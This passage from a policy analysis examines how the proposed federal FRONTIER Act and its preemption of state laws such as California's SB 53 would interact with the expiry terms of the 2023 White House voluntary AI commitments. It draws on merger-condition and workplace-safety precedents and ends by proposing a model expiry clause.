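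However, these checks concern only catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as SB 53 does. They would not include outside experts' tests for bias in a model's hiring advice, which the 2023 promise covers. The yearly audits and six-monthly assessments also aren't tied to model releases, so a company could release a model between two of them.

If a company treated red-teaming as a single issue, its promise would end when the federal duty began. The duty would be better enforced than the promise, but it would cover only catastrophic risks, so the company would no longer be committed to testing for bias or everyday misuse.

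#### Security of model weights

The promise to secure model weights would lose the least coverage. The bill requires a large developer's framework to cover the security of nonpublic weights against unauthorized changes or transfer, and gives the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements. Any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if it harmed no one.

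The 2023 text mentions programs to detect insider threats, but the bill doesn't. The department could require them in its minimum standards, and the compliance study found only one signatory with such a program. A general duty enforced by a regulator would probably protect weights better than the more specific promise has. But the framework duty applies only to large developers with a frontier model, so, as with SB 53, a signatory with smaller models might claim release from the promise without being bound by the law.

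#### Content labeling

The FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to watermark AI-generated content or record its origin. The labeling promise would therefore continue unless the commitments all expire together. In that case, it could end without a federal rule to replace it.

State law matters more here. According to a document from Trahan's office quoted by Roll Call, the laws that the June draft would displace include the watermarking part of California's SB 942 and AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Under that draft, a signatory could have been freed from a state duty and claimed release from its promise on the same day. The July bill leaves both laws in place because neither deals with catastrophic risk.

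#### When an incomplete law is still better

A law can cover less than a promise and still do more good, because companies are more likely to obey it. Suppose companies keep a share *k* of what they promised, the law covers a share *s* of the promise's value, and companies obey a share *e* of the law. Replacing the promise with the law is an improvement if:

*es* > *k*

The signatories' average score of 53% in the compliance study can serve as a rough stand-in for *k*. If companies obeyed 95% of the law, it would have to cover more than about 56% of the promise's value to be better than the promise alone. A law covering 60% would deliver 57% of the full value, compared with an estimated 53% for the promise.

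But the promise could continue for the part the law leaves out. If companies still kept 53% of that part, the law and the promise together would deliver about 78%. Letting the promise expire would therefore reduce the total by 21 percentage points, even though the law alone would improve on the promise alone. This calculation leaves out one large benefit of a law, which is that it also binds companies that never signed.

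### What section 9 would take from the states

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification of how a developer handles that risk, and reporting of safety incidents to government. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the sponsors had in mind.

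California might argue that the word "new" limits the ban to laws later than SB 53, whose obligations have applied since January 2026. The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise, and so does the ban on *enforcing* laws as well as adopting them. A court would probably side with the sponsors, but a state could still litigate the wording.

Timing is a more serious problem. Section 9 has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports, and the duty to retain a verification organization would begin a year after the department licensed the first one able to take a client. For much of that time, California could not enforce its own rules on frameworks, and the federal ones would not yet apply. Developers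 would have to publish a report with each new model immediately, although part of each report describes assessments under a framework that might not exist yet.

Section 9 also protects anyone who trains or owns an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to developers above 10^26 operations. A state could not make the developer of a small, specialized biology model disclose how it manages the risk of helping someone build a weapon, even though the federal bill requires nothing of that developer. President Biden's order had set a separate, lower threshold for biology models.

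Incident reporting rules have the same mismatch. The bill would stop states from requiring reports of a "material failure of a safety mitigation", such as a widely shared trick that gets past a model's safeguards. Its own list of critical safety incidents includes such a failure only if it leads to something worse, like loss of control.

The FRONTIER Act still lets states keep general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate how people use AI, protect children and control their own purchases. SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers would probably survive too, since it falls outside the three areas of disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. That matters because the bill has no whistleblower provisions of its own. California could also argue that it may still require developers to follow the frameworks they publish, since that requirement falls outside those areas as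 well.

A state might even be able to pass a general duty of care for frontier developers. But one of the savings provisions lets states regulate users of AI only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers over training or release. A company would cite that as a sign that Congress wanted to keep states out of the whole subject.

### Preemption that runs out

The June draft's three-year limit would have worked very differently from the sunsets on companies' promises. A state law that federal law preempts generally stays on the books, and the state can enforce it again once the preemption ends. If Congress had done nothing for three years, SB 53 would have become enforceable again.

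If preemption expired by default, companies would have to ask Congress to renew it, because they want a single national rule, much as banks and utilities want the cyber law's legal protection. Lawmakers could then demand stronger safety duties in exchange. A conditional clause in a company's promise doesn't pressure the company to return to Congress.

The draft weakened this advantage by also setting a limit of three years after enactment on the authority it gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit. The center would have licensed the outside verifiers and received incident reports. If Congress did not act before the deadline, the states would regain their powers just as the center lost its authority to run the federal system. Companies would face state laws again but might escape the federal checks they liked least. NetChoice, a technology industry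 group that generally supported the effort, had already objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

States might not be ready either. A state office with no law to enforce for three years may have reassigned its staff, and developers will have organized their reports around federal forms. Congress could also renew the preemption for a few months at a time, as it has done with the cyber law, leaving states and developers unsure which rules would apply next.

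The FRONTIER Act's preemption of state law continues unless Congress changes it. This default favors companies, because one that is content with the federal rules can oppose any new bill. The Commerce Department can't widen the law's reach on its own, because the bill lets it raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall below the federal threshold while section 9 still barred states from requiring disclosure about them.

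The June draft has an end date, but its ban on state laws about developing AI would have reached training data and watermarking, which the July bill leaves to the states. A state that cares mainly about those subjects would do better under the July bill's permanent preemption of a narrow field, while one that wants to set its own rules on catastrophic risk would do better under the draft.

### California's test for a federal substitute

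SB 53 already provides for federal rules to take over part of its work, but California keeps control of the handover. The provision covers only incident reporting and works in four steps:

1. California's Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
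2. A developer that wants to use the federal route declares this to the office.
3. The developer then complies with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones. If it breaks the federal rules, it also breaks California law.
4. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation. The office must revoke it if the federal rules no longer meet the conditions.

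Unlike the White House commitments, SB 53 specifies who makes the comparison. Under its provision on guidance documents, if the office designated a voluntary federal standard and a developer chose to rely on it, failing to meet that standard would become a violation of state law.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would probably pass California's test. They set a shorter deadline than SB 53 and cover the theft of model weights even when nobody is hurt, which SB 53 does not. The federal reports would go to the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could request copies, but SB 53 doesn't require a federal substitute to send reports to California.

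In practice section 9 would make the test pointless, since California couldn't enforce its own reporting rules against a company that failed the test. Suppose the Commerce Department later weakened the federal rules by raising the computing threshold so far that several developers no longer had to report incidents. Under SB 53, the office would have to withdraw the designation once the federal rules were no longer equivalent, and those developers would have to report to California again. Under section 9, California could only ask Congress or the department to reconsider.

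SB 53's approach applies only to incident reports, so a developer would still have to satisfy separate state and federal rules on frameworks and model reports, even if the federal rules were stricter. Supporters of preemption want to remove that duplication.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like the FRONTIER Act, it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Section 9 would apply to the RAISE Act regardless of what New York law provides about federal equivalents, because a state's test for accepting a substitute matters only while the state can enforce its own rules. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act in 2026, New York could have lost most of its law before it took effect.

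### The argument over a single national rule

Supporters of preemption say a model is the same product in every state, so developers should not have to follow fifty versions of the same duty. Representative Erin Houchin, who backed both House proposals, warned of a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" that would slow American companies and do little for consumers. Trahan's office argued that transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards belong at the federal level. The federal government can also check claims about biological or cyber weapons against classified information, which most state agencies can't do.

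On frontier safety, though, the patchwork of state laws is still small. Zweifel-Keegan, an analyst at a privacy professionals' association, finds in *A view from DC* that the June draft is remarkably similar in scope to the California, New York and Illinois measures but would impose far larger penalties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* likewise describes adjustments to the state approach, including a changed definition of a critical safety incident. Companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI can probably afford to meet the strictest of three similar laws. The burden would grow if many more states legislated or if their rules began to conflict.

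Opponents worry more about limits on future state laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". By that test, the FRONTIER Act does well on large developers, whose federal duties would mostly exceed those in SB 53. It does poorly on small developers and failed safeguards, where section 9 blocks state rules without adding federal ones.

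Drawing the boundary by subject is also difficult. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* raises the question of where development ends and deployment begins. For example, a developer may build a watermark into a model, but the watermark matters only when someone uses the model to make a picture. The sponsors counted part of California's watermarking law as a rule about development, but a court might have disagreed.

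The FRONTIER Act offers states some compensation by letting their attorneys general enforce the federal duties and sue for the same penalties as the US attorney general. But states must stay out of a dispute while a federal case over it is pending, and a state case already under way stops if the federal government sues. A state could still act when federal officials did nothing, but a slow or half-hearted federal case could delay it for years.

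The case for one national rule is strongest for incident reports, since a company whose model weights have been stolen shouldn't have to spend the first three days filling in a different form for each state. The case is much weaker where Congress has made no rule. Congress has yet to pass a binding law on frontier AI, so a broad ban on state rules would restrain the only American legislatures that have passed one.

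## How to write an expiry clause that leaves no gap

Drafters could close most of the gaps in the expiry sentence of the 2023 White House commitments by borrowing provisions from workplace safety law, merger approvals and the general rules for reading federal statutes. Almost every improvement has a drawback for the companies or the government, and companies may refuse to sign if the terms get too strict.

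### Which promise ends, and when

In December 2006, AT&T sent the Federal Communications Commission a long list of promises to win approval for its purchase of BellSouth, another telephone company. The promises appear in a letter, *Notice of Ex Parte Communication* (Quinn, 2006). One was to maintain net neutrality, meaning that AT&T would not favor or slow internet traffic because of where it came from. That promise would end after two years or on "the effective date of any legislation enacted by Congress" that substantially addressed the subject, whichever came first.

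AT&T's wording makes clear whose law counts, unlike the White House's. But a law can take effect long before it requires anyone to do anything. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 handled this better. According to the U.S. Code's *Geographic applicability; judicial enforcement; applicability to existing standards*, older federal workplace standards ended only on "the effective date of corresponding standards" under the new act, so none ended just because the act itself took effect in April 1971. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears disputes over safety citations, explains that Congress turned the old standards into temporary ones under the new act so they would last until they were replaced.

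An AI clause could go further and wait until the new duty is enforceable against the company. If EU law counted, the promise would then end in August 2026, when enforcement powers began, instead of August 2025. This wording would also prevent a law from ending the promises of companies it doesn't bind. The drawback is that a company must keep its promise while preparing for the law, and must do so for longer whenever the government postpones the law.

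AT&T's letter also gave its promises separate end dates. The default was 42 months, but promises about dedicated business lines lasted 48 months. One reporting duty would end early if the FCC adopted its own reporting rules, while the other promises would continue. Sprint (2007), a rival that later relied on the promises, notes that the FCC made them binding conditions of the merger. Letting promises expire separately takes more drafting and more decisions, and it can leave an odd one in force by itself, such as the White House promise on climate change and cancer.

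### How strong the law must be, and who judges

AT&T's net neutrality promise would have ended even if Congress had passed a weak law on the subject. The FCC's *Conditions* (2011) for Comcast's takeover of NBCUniversal had a similar flaw. Comcast had to keep carrying certain educational stations that gave up their broadcast frequencies. This duty lasted until the end of 2017 or until the FCC issued general rules "regarding the subject matter", and even a rule letting cable companies drop those stations would have qualified.

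The workplace safety act, by contrast, let a new standard replace an old one only if the secretary of labor found it "more effective". That test is slightly too demanding for a voluntary promise, because a law that required exactly as much as the promise would not end it. It should be enough for the law to require at least as much, a test close to the one SB 53 uses for federal incident reporting.

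A stricter test makes companies less willing to sign. In the earlier example, signing with an expiry clause cost the firm 4.75 on average and not signing cost 5. Let *u* be the chance that a law, once passed, fails the strictness test and leaves the firm paying for both the law and the promise. Signing then costs:

0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (10 + 3*u*) = 4.75 + 0.75*u*

This is below 5 only if *u* is less than one third, so the firm would accept the test only if it expected more than two thirds of the likely laws to pass it. The limit would be tighter if weak laws cost the firm less than 10, because it would then gain less from making a law less likely.

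Someone also has to apply the test. The secretary of labor had legal authority to compare workplace standards, and Section 6 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act also requires the secretary to publish reasons in the Federal Register when issuing a standard. A voluntary promise can't give an agency that authority. A president could order an agency to compare AI laws with the companies' promises, but the next president could cancel the order. If an administration wanted companies to have fewer duties, its agency might also declare a weak law good enough.

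Companies could instead agree to accept an outside arbitrator's decision. The 2011 conditions let cable, satellite and online rivals take disputes over Comcast's programming to an arbitrator, who had 90 days to decide. If the dispute was over a contract renewal, the old terms continued in the meantime. An AI clause should have the same default, so that a promise continues until the arbitrator decides it has ended. But Comcast's rivals could ask a court to enforce the arbitrator's award, while an AI company that ignored a finding about a purely voluntary promise would mainly risk its reputation.

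### Unfinished work and failed laws

The U.S. Code's general savings clause, *Repeal of statutes as affecting existing liabilities* (2023), preserves penalties already incurred when a federal statute is repealed or a temporary one expires, unless Congress expressly provides otherwise. It doesn't apply to voluntary commitments, so they need their own savings clause.

When the FCC replaced its 2006 conditions on Comcast in 2011, it preserved any arbitration that a rival had formally demanded by the date of the order. That cutoff was harsh on rivals with good complaints they had not yet filed. An AI expiry clause should instead depend on when the event happened, so that a company that discovers a dangerous flaw the week before its promise ends still has to finish the review and publish any report it owes. This is one of the less burdensome improvements, since it adds only some overlap with reports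 under the new law.

A promise also needs express wording to return after a law fails. Even a repealed statute does not return by default. Under the U.S. Code's *Repeal of repealing act*, if Congress repeals an act that repealed an earlier one, the earlier act does not return unless Congress expressly revives it.

Comcast's net neutrality promise avoided the problem because it did not depend on the FCC's new rules for the whole industry. Next TV's *Comcast/NBCU Down With D.C. Deals* reported that the company would have to follow the conditions for seven years, whatever happened to those rules in court. A federal appeals court struck down the main parts of the rules in January 2014, and Comcast remained bound. The drawback of this approach is that the company has two sets of duties whenever the law is in force. A commitment that lapses and then revives if the law fails avoids that overlap,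 but the company may have reassigned its staff by then.

### Review dates and early renewal

A promise meant to last until a law passes needs a review date, but that date shouldn't end the promise. AT&T's net neutrality promise ended two years after its merger closed on December 29, 2006, though Congress had passed no net neutrality law. The FCC didn't adopt general rules until December 2010. The workplace safety act set a deadline without creating such a gap. It gave the secretary of labor three years to recommend ways of avoiding duplication with other federal laws, and no standard expired if the report was late. A review takes staff time and can become a formality, but it would at least show which companies still keep their promises.

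*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests another safeguard, for commitments that hardware would enforce. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks how the owner uses it. An owner could bind its chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, with no way to cancel, and prove to others that it had done so. Owners would also commit to renewing some time before the period ended. If one failed to renew, the others would have a warning while its chips were still bound.

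The system is only a proposal, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. They also suggest that chips could fall back to a simple, fairly restrictive set of rules when the current set expires, which would give the owner a reason to renew. A company that makes an ordinary promise has the opposite incentive, because it is freer once the promise expires.

Workplace law already has a deadline for early renewal. An employer that can't meet a new standard in time can get a temporary exemption for up to a year. The employer can renew it at most twice, and must apply at least 90 days before the exemption ends. A promise with no fixed term has no renewal date, but a notice period can give the same warning. A company that wanted to leave would announce it and keep the promise for another year. The drawback is that the clause would openly acknowledge that the company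 is free to leave.

### When a promise outlives the law

A promise written to survive the failure of a law can end up conflicting with other laws. In July 2023, two weeks before the first companies signed AI commitments at the White House, truck makers and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) agreed to the Clean Truck Partnership. California needs federal waivers to enforce its own vehicle emissions rules. The makers promised to meet those rules "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation challenging the waivers" (quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking). In return, CARB offered at least four years' notice of new requirements and three years of stable rules.

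Congress then canceled the waivers in May 2025, according to Alston & Bird (2026). The truck makers argued that the way the waivers ended had made the agreement unviable. California told them to comply anyway, but on August 7 the Justice Department told three of them to "cease-and-desist", according to Transport Topics' *Truck OEMs Score Win Over CARB in Clean Trucks Lawsuit*. Four makers sued, and CCJ's *OEMs win first round of CARB's Clean Truck lawsuit* reports that a court barred CARB from enforcing the agreement while the case continued. Two challenges were still pending in June 2026.

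The drafters had planned for defeat in court but not for an act of Congress. An AI clause can avoid that mistake by reviving a promise whenever the law stops being enforceable, for any reason. But better wording would not have settled the makers' larger claim that federal law overrides the whole agreement. An AI company that promised to publish its test results could face a similar conflict if a later law required some of them to be kept secret. Its promise would need an exception for disclosures the law forbids, although companies might interpret that exception too broadly.

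Joint promises also carry an antitrust risk. The FTC objected that four companies with roughly 99% of the heavy truck market had agreed with each other, as well as with CARB, to cap sales of some products. Nebraska's attorney general had sued the truck makers in November 2024 for signing the agreement, and the two sides later agreed to dismiss the case, according to the attorney general's office. Promises to test AI models don't restrict sales, but a joint promise to withhold dangerous models would. Companies can reduce this risk by making their promises separately.

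These agreements also show why companies accept strict terms. AT&T called its promises "wholly unnecessary", but to get its merger approved, it let the FCC enforce them, agreed that an officer would certify compliance every year, and promised not to use later regulatory relief to escape them. The White House had no such approval to offer AI companies in 2023. To get the terms below, a government would probably need to offer something in return, such as contracts or legal protection for companies that share information about threats.

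### A model clause

> Each commitment continues until the reviewer publishes a reasoned finding that an enforceable federal law requires at least as much of the company on that subject. If the law matches only part of a commitment, the rest continues. The company must finish reports already due and incident reviews already begun. If the law stops being enforceable, the commitment resumes at once. The reviewer reports publicly on every commitment every two years. A company may withdraw only after a year's public notice. No commitment requires unlawful conduct.

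A real clause would name the reviewer, such as an agency or an arbitrator that the government and the companies choose together. Suppose a company signed the 2023 promises with this clause instead of the original expiry sentence.

#### A strong law that is delayed

In March 2027 Congress passes a law requiring outside experts to test every new frontier model for all the risks named in 2023. The law takes effect immediately, but nobody has to test anything until an agency issues rules. The rules are due in March 2028 and arrive in September 2029.

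Under the 2023 sentence, the company could choose a literal reading of "come into force" and stop testing in March 2027, leaving a gap of 30 months. Under the model clause, it would have to keep testing at least until September 2029, and after that until the reviewer made a finding. If the finding took six months, both the promise and the law would require the same tests during that time, which should add little work. The company's other promises, such as bounties for people who find flaws, would continue.

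#### A weak law that passes

Suppose instead that the law, enforceable from January 2028, only requires developers to run their own tests for catastrophic risks and send the results confidentially to an agency. Under the 2023 sentence, a company could argue that the law covers substantially the same issue and so drop its outside testing and bias tests.

Under the model clause, the reviewer could release the company only from its promise to run internal tests for catastrophic risks. The company would still have to provide the outside testing, the tests for bias and the public reports. It might resent this if rivals that never signed had to meet only the legal minimum, and it could give notice that it was withdrawing. The public would lose the extra tests a year later, but would know in advance and could press Congress for a stronger law. If the law also preempted state rules, the promise would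 remain in force because it isn't a state law.

#### A law struck down after a year

Suppose the strong law becomes enforceable in January 2028, the reviewer releases the company from its testing promise, and a court strikes the law down in January 2029. The 2023 sentence does not cover this case. The company could argue that its promise ended in 2028 and that the ruling did not revive it. A critic could reply that an unconstitutional law never validly came into force, but by then the company might have closed its testing program.

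Under the model clause, the promise would resume on the day of the ruling, but there could still be a gap of some weeks while the company rebuilt anything it had closed. Also, if an AI model caused an incident in December 2028 and the company had not yet reported it under the law, the revived promise would not clearly require a report. A longer clause could cover events that happened while the law was in force.
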